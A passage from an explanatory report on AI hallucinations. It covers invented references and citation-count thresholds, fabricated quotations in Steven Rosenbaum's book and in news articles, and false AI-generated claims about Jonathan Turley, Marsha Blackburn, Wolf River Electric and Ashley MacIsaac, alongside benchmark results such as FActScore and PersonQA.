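Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation. Even within a narrow field, some topics are crowded, and researchers on those topics publish more and collect more citations. If they also use AI more, invented references will tend to credit prolific people even when the model picks names at random from everyone working on the topic. The SPECTER2 step does not remove this problem, because it is used to identify which researcher a name refers to, not to match invented and real references by topic.

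One result weakens the topic explanation. Zhao and colleagues also compared the real references in papers that contained invented ones with references in other papers from the same month and subfield, with equally long reference lists. The real references also favored more productive and more cited researchers, which suggests that a chatbot had recommended some of them too. But the papers with invented references had less experienced authors than average, and newcomers may rely on famous names with or without a chatbot.

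The procedure for matching names may also exaggerate the difference. Anyone who wrote a real cited paper has at least that paper on record, but a researcher credited with an invented paper can be found only through other work on the subject. Researchers with few publications are therefore more likely to be missing from the invented group. The procedure can also combine the publications of several people who share a name. The nonexistent paper in Google Scholar is credited to Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang, names that many real people have.

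Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, describes authors who do not exist, with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Together with the 22.2% figure, this means famous names are only part of the pattern. When a model names a real person, fame probably affects the choice, but the audit cannot separate the effect of fame from that of topic. A better test would be to ask one model for references on many topics and check whether the best-known researchers appear more often than their share of each topic's papers would predict.

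### Citation counts and memorized references

Audits of published papers cannot show which model the authors used or what they asked it. Niimi (2026) controlled both in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* by asking GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, without web access. Of the 100 references the model produced, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some false details, and 17 matched no known paper.

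GPT-4.1 had no way to decline, because the required output format was a structured list of five papers without any explanation. It could leave a field blank when unsure, but could not say that it knew of no suitable paper. The results therefore show what the model gets wrong when it has to answer, but are little evidence of how often it would invent references in an ordinary conversation.

Niimi used citation counts to estimate how often a paper's details appear in training text. References scored 2 if entirely correct, 1 if partly correct and 0 if invented. Those above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245, while those below it averaged 0.725. For references that matched real papers, Niimi also scored how closely the generated text resembled the correct reference, with a maximum of 1. This similarity score rose by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in citations.

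To look for thresholds, Niimi rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1 and fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523x))

where x is the natural logarithm of the citation count. The curve reaches its halfway point when x is 2.360/0.523, or about 4.51, which corresponds to roughly 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where GPT-4.1 begins to shift from assembling plausible details to recalling a particular reference.

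Niimi took the upper threshold, near 1,200 citations, from the scores of highly cited papers rather than from the curve. Those scores clustered near the maximum, and the threshold is the lowest citation count in that cluster, 1,248. An earlier version of the study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), gave the thresholds as roughly 100 and 1,000 for the same number of references. These rounder figures suit the evidence better, because the evidence is 100 references from one model in one discipline.

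GPT-4.1 sometimes made errors even in references to papers far above the upper threshold. The most cited of these, with 19,612 citations, was the paper in which Ian Goodfellow and coauthors introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images. GPT-4.1 listed the authors correctly but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi attributes the error to interference between similar references. The subtitle belongs to a well-known 2013 survey of another subject, and Yoshua Bengio was an author of both papers.

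Language models also reproduce some details much more reliably than others. Among the 68 partly correct references, titles and first authors became more accurate as citation counts rose, beginning at fairly low counts. Coauthors and journal names were rarely right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many kinds of text, whereas page numbers hardly ever appear outside reference lists.

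The year of publication showed no relation to citations. Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 guesses a year from the period when research on the topic was most active. A simpler explanation is that the prompt called for recent papers and had the year 2023 in its template. The four faulty references that Niimi prints beside the correct ones are all dated 2023, though the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

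Language models cite well-known papers more accurately even when they can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for full references, with search switched on. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for highly cited older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still rely heavily on memory. Search engines had probably not yet indexed some of the newest papers, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, although its training data ended before either year.

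### Famous papers and famous authors

Models are more accurate about highly cited papers, but they also seem to attribute nonexistent papers to highly cited researchers. Both can be true because a famous author has usually written only a few famous papers.

A researcher might have 300 papers and 60,000 citations, with 50,000 of those citations going to just five papers. The other 295 would average about 34 citations each, well below Niimi's lower threshold. The researcher's name would appear in training text tens of thousands of times, mostly beside the same five titles. A model asked for one of those five papers will probably give the right title and authors. If it is asked for a paper on a narrower topic in the researcher's specialty, it is still likely to write the researcher's name, but it may have stored no title to go with it. It can then invent a title or, as in the Karpathy answer,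 use the title of somebody else's famous paper.

The name is common, but it rarely appears together with most of the titles. A paper's citation count should therefore predict a correct reference better than its author's fame does. Niimi did not test this directly, because the questions in the experiment were about topics and Niimi did not measure the authors' fame.

A model can also give the wrong authors for a familiar title. Niimi found that full author lists become reliable only at much higher citation counts than titles do. A model may therefore have stored the title and venue of "Programming Is Hard" but not who wrote it. Weintrop, Krishnamurthi and Fox would then be plausible names for it to supply.

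## Invented quotations in "The Future of Truth" and older misquotations

An invented quotation, words attributed to a real person but found in no source, is harder to expose than an invented reference, because databases list most scientific papers but nobody keeps a comparable list of everything a person has said. In May 2026 *The New York Times* found several invented quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book by the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum about how AI affects truth. The newspaper's reporter identified them partly by asking the people quoted whether the words were theirs.

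### How Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude

Five days after the book went on sale, Benjamin Mullin, a media reporter at the Times, telephoned Rosenbaum to ask for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The next day, May 18, Rosenbaum acknowledged "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes". The Times published its findings on May 19, and the Miami Herald also ran the article, under the title *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. In the sections he reviewed, Mullin had found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations and many accurate ones.

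Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgments that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He gave a fuller account in October in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026). He started the book before either chatbot existed, and did the early research with Google, academic papers and other books. Later he used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, yet 26 quotations failed when he checked them after publication. *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026) puts the number of quotations fabricated by AI at about 20. The counts may differ because a real quotation with the wrong source would fail a check but isn't fabricated.

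According to Rosenbaum, AI also "fixed" some quotations during editing, so a false quotation could have entered the book in at least two ways. A chatbot may have supplied it when he was looking for material, or may have reworded a genuine quotation while polishing his prose. Only the first resembles the Karpathy answer, because in the second the model had the right words in its prompt and changed them. In his statement to the Times, Rosenbaum named both chatbots but didn't link either to a particular quotation.

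Editing removed the most obvious inventions, so the false quotations that reached print probably look more convincing than a chatbot's typical ones. Rosenbaum recalls that the early errors were easy to catch because they came with dead links, false identifiers for academic papers or no source at all. Some that read smoothly got through, although about 30 people worked on the book.

### Swisher, Barrett and Broussard

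In a chapter about AI lies, Rosenbaum quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher as writing that "the most sophisticated AI language model is like a mirror". The supposed quotation also describes the model as empty behind the surface and not bound by Asimov's laws, the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Swisher told the Times that she "never said that" and that ChatGPT made her sound as if she had "a stick up my butt". The passage is profile-consistent only in a weak sense, because it suits her topic but not her style, and almost any commentator on AI could have written it.

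Rosenbaum attributed two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made*, a book by Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University. One said that "emotions aren't just reactions to truth" but the way people construct it. Barrett replied that the lines are not in the book and are also wrong. In her view, emotions are not reactions at all, and the signals that reach the brain are neither emotional nor social until the brain gives them that meaning. The invented lines combine the best-known idea in her work, that the brain constructs emotions, with claims she rejects. A reader who knew her theory only by reputation would have had little reason to doubt them.

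Rosenbaum quoted Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, and gave her 2018 book *Artificial Unintelligence* as the source, but she said the words in 2023 on the radio show *Marketplace Tech*. A model could make this error if it had stored the remark without its origin and then supplied the title that most often appears beside her name. How often names and titles appear together also predicts some errors about films and songs. But a person with untidy notes could make the same mistake, and Broussard said it could be either a hallucination or a misattribution.

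The philosopher Lee McIntyre confirmed only part of a quotation attributed to him. He confirmed the phrase "a form of ideological supremacy" but not the words that followed, which described people using falsehood "to displace truth as a societal value". McIntyre told the Times that the ideas were in keeping with his work and that the disputed part would have been acceptable as a paraphrase.

| Person quoted | Are the words real? | Is the source right? | Does the content fit the person? |
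|---|---|---|---|
| Swisher | No | No | The topic does, the style does not |
| Barrett | No | No | The topic does, the claims contradict her |
| Broussard | Yes | No | Yes |
| McIntyre | In part | Not for the invented part | Yes, by his own account |

### Rosenbaum's defense and his critics

Rosenbaum took responsibility for the errors but said they did not weaken the book's larger questions. If the episode was a warning about AI-assisted research, he told the Times, "that is why I wrote the book". He paid for a page-by-page correction and published a revised edition, in which he quotes Swisher correctly after confirming the words with her. According to Harbinger, he now advises people to open every link a chatbot gives them and check that the exact words are on the page.

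He also suggests in his October account that hallucinations may be part of AI companies' business model, because they prefer charming answers to true ones. He asked ChatGPT for OpenAI's position on truth and printed its reply as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". Readers could again mistake a generated sentence for somebody's position, since a chatbot's output is not a statement by its developer.

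Futurism's *Amateur Hour* argues that invented quotations were already a well-known risk and that a writer on this subject should have checked harder. Miller's Book Review's *The Wrong Fight over AI and Writing* adds that Rosenbaum misinterpreted source material, a fault that a search for the exact words would not reveal. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, cites detection software that classified 53% of the book as AI-generated and another 9% as probably AI-assisted. Rosenbaum insists that he wrote the book himself. Detection software can misjudge human prose, and those percentages do not show how a particular quotation arose. Ethics Unwrapped still recommends the book for its subject and its long list of sources.

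Steve Fuller, who wrote a book on post-truth politics and whom Rosenbaum had interviewed, offers a more unusual defense. In Rosenbaum's MediaPost column *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026), Fuller suggests that AI's mixing of quotations "might end up producing something that effectively is the truth". McIntyre's reply gives this some support, since he accepted the ideas as his own, but Barrett's counts against it because the mixing produced claims she considers false. Even where the ideas are right, readers take quotation marks to mean that the person used those words.

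### Summaries printed as quotations

Some invented quotations begin as a chatbot's summary of what a person thinks. The Times itself printed one on April 14, 2026, when its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as calling members of Parliament who had switched parties "turncoats". The quotation supposedly came from a March speech, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* recounts that, a day after the quotation was printed, a reader named Iris told the reporter on Bluesky that the words were in none of the March speeches she could find.

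The Times corrected the article on May 1. The newspaper explained in an editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that an AI tool had summarized Poilievre's views and "rendered" the summary "as a quotation". The article now quotes a speech from April, in which he did not use the word "turncoats". The summary may have described his general position fairly, but it attributed an insult to him, and readers judge politicians by such words.

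Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, made the same kind of error many times. He became a fellow in journalism and society at the publisher Mediahuis in October 2025, and 15 of the 53 pieces he wrote in that role contained false quotations, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). Seven of the people he quoted told NRC they never made the statements. Desmarais reports in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (2026) that Vandermeersch used ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool to summarize long reports and trusted the results. He had found AI-generated quotations in two of his articles months earlier but had not corrected them. Mediahuis suspended him in March 2026.

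Vandermeersch attributed quotations to eight people and cited CJR's Journalism 2050 issue as the source, but the statements were not there. Menno van den Bos, the freelance journalist who uncovered the problem, could not find them anywhere else either. Vandermeersch said he should have presented the words as paraphrases, but there seem to have been no original statements to paraphrase. One of the people he misquoted rejects his explanation in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026).

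A journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarize expert quotations from an earlier article, but the tool never received the article and produced made-up results, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*. Without the document, a model has only the request and its own parameters to work from, but the user still sees a fluent summary.

### Invented quotations from real court decisions

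Lawyers have submitted invented quotations to courts, where the other side or the judge can check them against published decisions. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. A few of the cited cases did not exist, but most were real decisions that did not contain the quoted words. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 and published its opinion as a warning.

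The lawyer explained that he had drafted the briefs himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing and filed them without reading the new text. His account resembles Rosenbaum's remark about "fixed" quotations. A chatbot that rewrites a passage generates it again token by token, so it may not copy the words inside quotation marks exactly. It can also add a quotation where the draft had only a citation.

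Quotations from a court decision can be checked more conclusively than quotations of a person's speech, because the complete text is available. If a quotation is not in the decision, it is false. Nobody could prove by searching that Swisher never said the words attributed to her, because she has spoken for many hours on podcasts and at public events.

### A saying wrongly credited to Einstein

Many false quotations are older than chatbots. People often credit Albert Einstein with the saying that insanity is doing the same thing over and over again and expecting different results. Quote Investigator, a website that traces the origins of sayings, found no substantive evidence that he said or wrote it. The earliest close match it found appeared in October 1981, 26 years after Einstein's death, in a Tennessee newspaper article about a meeting of Al-Anon, a support group for relatives of alcoholics.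 Narcotics Anonymous used a similar line that year, and Rita Mae Brown gave the saying to a character in her novel *Sudden Death* (1983), before people began crediting it to Einstein.

A model that credits the saying to Einstein repeats an inherited misattribution, one that people had already spread. Pretraining directly encourages this. Suppose the saying is followed by a name 1,000 times in the training text, and 900 of those times the name is Einstein. A model that learned only these frequencies would give "Einstein" a probability of 0.9. Giving a higher probability to "unknown" would make it worse at predicting the text, even though "unknown" is the better answer.

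Corrections such as Quote Investigator's are probably in the training text too, but repetitions of the error far outnumber them. Each correction also puts Einstein's name next to the saying. Post-training can teach a model to prefer the correction if the model has stored it.

Inherited misattributions differ from invented quotations in what the model has learned. No one seems to have linked Swisher to the mirror passage before Rosenbaum's book, so a model that produced it had no such link to recall. When a model misattributes a quotation to Einstein, it recalls a very common association that is false. Teaching a model to decline when it has stored no answer might prevent invented quotations but would do little about inherited misattributions.

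### TruthfulQA and HALoGEN

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models for errors they learn from people. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including misquotations. The questions invite false answers that some people believe. The researchers call a model's false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the model is likely to give it because it appears in the training text. A model that declined to answer counted as truthful. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

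Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, as one would expect if the larger models had learned common errors more thoroughly. The result is now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced those models. Newer models may have trained on the questions and answers, which have been public since 2021. The scores cover all 38 categories, so they don't measure misquotation specifically.

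Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of errors in *HALoGEN*, a test of 14 models on nearly 11,000 prompts in nine domains, including programming and scientific references. They sort false statements into three types by comparing them with the training text. In Type A, the text contained the correct fact but the model recalled it wrongly. In Type B, the text itself contained the error, or the model took a true statement out of context. In Type C, which is fabrication, the text contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

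The Einstein saying is a Type B error. The mirror passage is probably Type C, though nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can search the training text of ChatGPT and Claude. Broussard's quotation would be Type A if the training text included a transcript of the radio interview and the model supplied the wrong source from memory. But a model may not store every fact in its training text, so a Type A error does not prove that the right answer was in the model's parameters.

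### How to tell an invention from an inherited error

Two searches can usually distinguish an invented quotation from an older misquotation. The first is for the exact words, without the name. A distinctive run of six to eight words works better than the whole quotation, because one changed word can make a longer search fail. If the words turn up, the second search is for earlier text that pairs them with the same person or source. Any match then has to lead back to an original speech, book or interview, since many web pages may copy the same mistake.

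| Exact words in earlier text? | Same name or source beside them? | Likeliest explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, and an original source confirms it | Genuine quotation | Broussard's words on the radio |
| Yes | Yes, but no original source supports it | Inherited misattribution | Einstein on insanity |
| Yes | No | New error in the name or source | Broussard's words credited to her book, if nobody had made that mistake before |
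| No | Not applicable | Invented quotation or altered wording | Swisher on the mirror |

Researchers need to search separately for each part of a mixed quotation such as McIntyre's. They can search a model's training text directly if it is public, as OLMo's is, but for ChatGPT or Claude they have to rely on books, news archives and transcripts.

The date of a match matters because the mirror passage now appears beside Swisher's name in news reports and commentaries, including those by Futurism and Ethics Unwrapped. A search without a cutoff date would find these pages, and it might then look as if a chatbot had copied an existing error. A model trained on them could also learn to attribute the passage to Swisher, just as one could learn to attribute "Nightshade Market" to Min Jin Lee, and the invention would then have become an inherited misattribution.

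A failed search does not prove that a quotation is invented. The words may come from a broadcast that nobody transcribed, a book that no search engine covers, or a translation with different wording. They may also have been in private training text that the public cannot search. The people quoted can help, but they don't remember everything they have said. McIntyre said he had never used the phrase, but added "to my knowledge", and the journalist in CJR spent a long time looking for a remark about "immersive knowledge" before concluding that it was not hers. A denial and a failed search together make a much stronger case than either alone.

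The published cases cannot show how often current models misquote people. Rosenbaum's 26 failures do not give a rate without the number of quotations that AI supplied correctly, and Vandermeersch's 15 out of 53 counts articles rather than quotations. To measure a rate, researchers would need to ask a model for quotations from many people whose complete works are searchable, then check every answer, including refusals.

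## False biographical details about public figures and organizations

A language model can invent an event in someone's life and then a quotation to support it. In spring 2023 ChatGPT included the law professor Jonathan Turley in a list of sexual harassment cases and quoted a Washington Post article as evidence. Nobody had accused him, and the article did not exist.

### Jonathan Turley and the trip to Alaska

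For his research, Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools. He requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. Turley (2023) reproduces the fourth example. In it, ChatGPT falsely claimed that a former student at Georgetown University Law Center had complained about Jonathan Turley's behavior on a law school trip to Alaska, and that the Washington Post had reported the complaint on March 21, 2018.

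ChatGPT placed Turley, a well-known law professor, at Georgetown University and invented an accusation, a trip and a source. He teaches at George Washington University, which is also in Washington, and has never taught at Georgetown. He also writes that he has not taken students on a trip of any kind in 35 years of teaching.

The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) describes the request as asking for a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone. In the wording Turley quotes, Volokh asked about law schools in general and named no one, so ChatGPT supplied Turley's name itself, much as models do with researchers' names when they invent references on a topic. The demand for five examples also gave it little room to decline. Turley adds that the answer seems to have contained baseless accusations against two other law professors.

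When the Post tried the same prompt on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, Bing repeated the claim about Turley. Bing could search the web, so it may have found the claim there rather than invented it again. Turley had described the false accusation in a USA Today column two days earlier. Microsoft told the Post it was taking steps to make its search results safe and accurate.

By then ChatGPT no longer named Turley in reply to Volokh's prompt, so OpenAI had apparently changed something. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* later found that ChatGPT broke whenever users asked about him. The cause was probably a block on his name, which would stop true answers as well as false ones without changing what the model had learned.

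### Marsha Blackburn and the 1987 campaign

At a Senate hearing on October 29, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, questioned a Google executive about Gemma, a family of models that developers can download. Gemma had generated false statements that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that Blackburn had defended him. The day after the hearing, she wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about another false answer.

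When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma answered that a state trooper had accused her of non-consensual acts during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate, and it gave links to news articles as support. The campaign was actually in 1998. Blackburn (2025) wrote in a letter that there was no such accusation or trooper, and that the links led to error pages and unrelated articles.

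| | Turley | Blackburn |
|---|---|---|
| True | He is a law professor in Washington | She ran for the Tennessee State Senate |
| Real detail replaced by a wrong one | Georgetown instead of George Washington University | 1987 instead of 1998 |
| Invented event | A harassment complaint about a trip to Alaska | An allegation by a state trooper |
| Invented evidence | A quotation from a Washington Post article | Links to news articles |

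Blackburn's case is closer than Turley's to the Karpathy question, because the prompt included her name and Gemma evidently recognized it, giving her correct state and former office. But the question was about an event that never happened, so the right answer was that no such accusation was known. Text that raises this question about a politician probably describes an accusation more often than it reports that none exists, which would make a false story a likely continuation.

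At the hearing, Google executive Markham Erickson called hallucinations a known issue that the company was working hard to reduce. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but continued to offer it to developers through a programming interface, according to Capitol Releases. Google argued in its written reply that hallucinations are inherent in all large language models and that the removal was enough to limit the risk, according to the summary in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025).

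Blackburn rejected both points. Developers already had copies of Gemma in hundreds of applications, and Google could not take those copies back. When she asked Gemini, Google's main consumer model, the same question, it did not invent an accusation. Castro (2025), in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, agrees that the accusation was false but stresses that it came from Gemma rather than Gemini. Blackburn's comparison shows that Google had a model that avoided this error, but one good answer is little evidence of how often Gemini invents other things.

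Blackburn also saw a pattern of bias against conservatives, and Turley suggested that political bias might have played a role in his own case, though he wasn't certain. A few examples from the targets themselves cannot establish whether the models are biased. Researchers would need to ask the models the same question about many politicians from each party, matched for fame, and count the invented accusations.

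On July 24, 2026, Google lost its attempt to have Starbuck's defamation suit dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision lets the case continue but does not establish that Google is liable.

### Wolf River Electric and somebody else's lawsuit

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota with about 200 employees, noticed in late 2024 that customers were canceling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, but the government had never sued Wolf River.

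The company blames AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* quotes one version that described the lawsuit as ongoing, so the false story seems to have varied between searches.

Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) notes that the attorney general had sued several other solar companies, so the summary attached a real lawsuit to the wrong firm. The summary listed sources, but Wolf River says none of them contained the claim. The error fits what is known of the company, a solar installer in the same state, but Wolf River is a local business and far less famous than Turley or Blackburn. Google's system was also working from search results, so the case is weak evidence of what a model recalls without them.

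Wolf River's damage is better documented than in most such cases. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the complaint's account of a customer who canceled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested these figures. The blog describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River has evidence of lost business and does not appear to be a public figure.

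Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court in June, but on January 9, 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had acted too late and sent the case back. The state court does not appear to have ruled on the merits since. A German court has already held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and the company plans to appeal, as Foo reports in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

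### Ashley MacIsaac and a man with the same last name

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, a community north of Halifax in Canada, canceled a concert by Ashley MacIsaac, an award-winning fiddler from Cape Breton, after seeing an AI Overview that falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* reports that the summary attributed several offenses to him and falsely listed him as being on the national sex offender registry.

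MacIsaac said he later learned that the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Google did not confirm this in its statement. It said that its features sometimes misinterpret web content or miss context, and that it uses such examples to improve the features. The First Nation publicly apologized to MacIsaac.

If MacIsaac's explanation is right, the AI connected true reports of a real man's convictions to the wrong person. As with inherited misattributions, training a model to decline to answer would do little here, because the articles it retrieves appear to contain the answer. The system would instead have to check that the person in each article has the same first name, age and occupation as the person in the search.

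Searching without the subject's name can help tell these errors apart, as it can with quotations. A search for the offenses would lead to the other man, and one for the Minnesota lawsuit to the other solar companies. A search for a state trooper's allegation in a 1987 Tennessee campaign should find only reports about Gemma's answer.

Models can probably also confuse namesakes when they answer without searching. During pretraining, text about two people called John Smith adjusts the same parameters through the same tokens, and only the surrounding words show which one is meant. If a prompt gives only the name, the model lacks that context and may give an obscure person the biography of a more famous namesake.

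MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for 1.5 million Canadian dollars, arguing that AI Overviews had a defective design. A notice ending the suit was filed on July 29 without explanation, according to Ridder (2026) in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, and no court tested his claims.

### Biographies split into single claims

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured how often models get biographies wrong. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, ranging from well known to very obscure.

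Annotators divided every biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Scoring whole sentences would have been too crude, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Other annotators then checked each statement against English Wikipedia. The score for one biography is

supported statements / all statements

and a system's score is the average over the biographies it actually wrote. Refusals do not count against it. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies. Counting those as zero would give an average of 50.0%, but dividing by the 85.8% that it did write gives 58.3%, its published score. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that almost never declined, scored 42.5%. Perplexity, which searched the web, scored 71.5%.

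ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people named most often in pretraining text to 16% for those named least often. All three systems also became less accurate toward the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is because opening details, such as nationality and profession, are more common in training text, and because early errors lead to later ones.

These scores are out of date, since developers have replaced the models several times. They also measure whether Wikipedia supports a statement, not whether it is true. Of 30 unsupported statements from Perplexity that Min and colleagues examined, three were annotators' mistakes and five were subjective remarks. Others were missing from the person's Wikipedia page, where readers would expect to find them if they were true.

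### Popularity and precision in newer models

Newer models are not always more accurate about famous subjects. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they could about a subject in short statements, then compared the statements with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that those texts support, and recall, the share of the texts' information that the model produces.

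The popularity test used a sample of 600 subjects of all kinds, including people, places and works. These were ranked by their number of Wikidata statements and divided into three groups of 200.

| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 Wikidata statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.374 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.472 |
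| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.690 | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.472 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.434 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.086 |

DeepSeek V3.2 was somewhat more precise about popular subjects, but the texts supported fewer than half of its statements even about them. GPT-5.4 became less precise as popularity rose, although it covered more of the known information. Neither result resembles ChatGPT's drop from 80% to 16% in 2023. However, the studies differ in their subjects as well as their models. Giordano and Razniewski excluded subjects with short articles or fewer than ten Wikidata statements, so their least popular group leaves out the most obscure subjects.

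The prompt may have contributed to GPT-5.4's decline. It suggested 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for others, which encourages a model to keep listing facts after it runs out of those it can recall reliably. A separate experiment supports this. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the suggested range from 5–10 facts to 50–100 for popular subjects, and from 1 to 5–10 for others, precision fell from 55.6% to 34.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 65.9% to 54.9% for GPT-5.4.

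The comparison texts probably also make models look less accurate on famous subjects than they are. In a sample of 100 subjects, 20 web documents held only 41% of the information found in 200 documents. People have written far more about a famous subject than 20 documents can cover, so a true but minor detail about it is more likely to count as unsupported. In the main experiment, across 20 models, the texts contradicted only 7.0% of statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 43.8%.

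People were the hardest of ten kinds of subject for all three models, mainly because of low recall. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 for any other kind of subject. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training has made GPT-5.4 decline questions about people even when it has the information. Such caution might prevent some false accusations, but it would also leave out true biographical details.

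### More accurate per claim, but more false claims

A famous person's biography can be more accurate per claim than an obscure person's and still contain more errors, because it is longer. Suppose DeepSeek V3.2 makes 75 statements about a famous person and 8 about a little-known one. These counts are hypothetical but fall within the ranges suggested in the prompt, and the precision figures are those measured for the model's most and least popular subjects.

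| | Famous person | Little-known person |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 75 | 8 |
| Precision | 0.480 | 0.374 |
| Supported statements | 75 × 0.480 = 36 | 8 × 0.374 ≈ 3 |
| Unsupported statements | 75 − 36 = 39 | 8 − 3 = 5 |

The famous person's biography has a higher share of supported statements but nearly eight times as many unsupported ones. Not all of the unsupported statements are false. In the main experiment, the texts contradicted about 12% of DeepSeek V3.2's unsupported statements. At that rate, the famous person's biography would contain about 4.6 contradicted statements (6% of all its statements) and the little-known person's about 0.6 (7%). The number of false statements could be higher, because some that the texts neither support nor contradict will also be false.

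With n statements and a precision of p, the number of unsupported statements is

n × (1 − p)

The famous person's biography therefore contains more of them whenever it is longer by a factor of at least

(1 − 0.374) / (1 − 0.480) ≈ 1.20

or about 20%. For ChatGPT in 2023, with scores of 80% and 16%, the factor would have been 0.84/0.20, or 4.2. The smaller the difference in precision, the less extra length it takes.

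Precision is more useful to someone who wants a single fact, such as a birthplace. Anyone publishing the whole biography has to find every error, and the famous person's biography contains more of them.

### Right and wrong answers on PersonQA

A similar trade-off appears in short answers when a model attempts more questions. PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test of questions about public figures. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the document published with the two models in April 2025, OpenAI reported these results alongside those of the older o1:

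| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI's o3 gave more right answers than o1, but also about twice as many false ones. OpenAI attributes both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures, and OpenAI noted that smaller models tend to know less about the world. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 49% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model.

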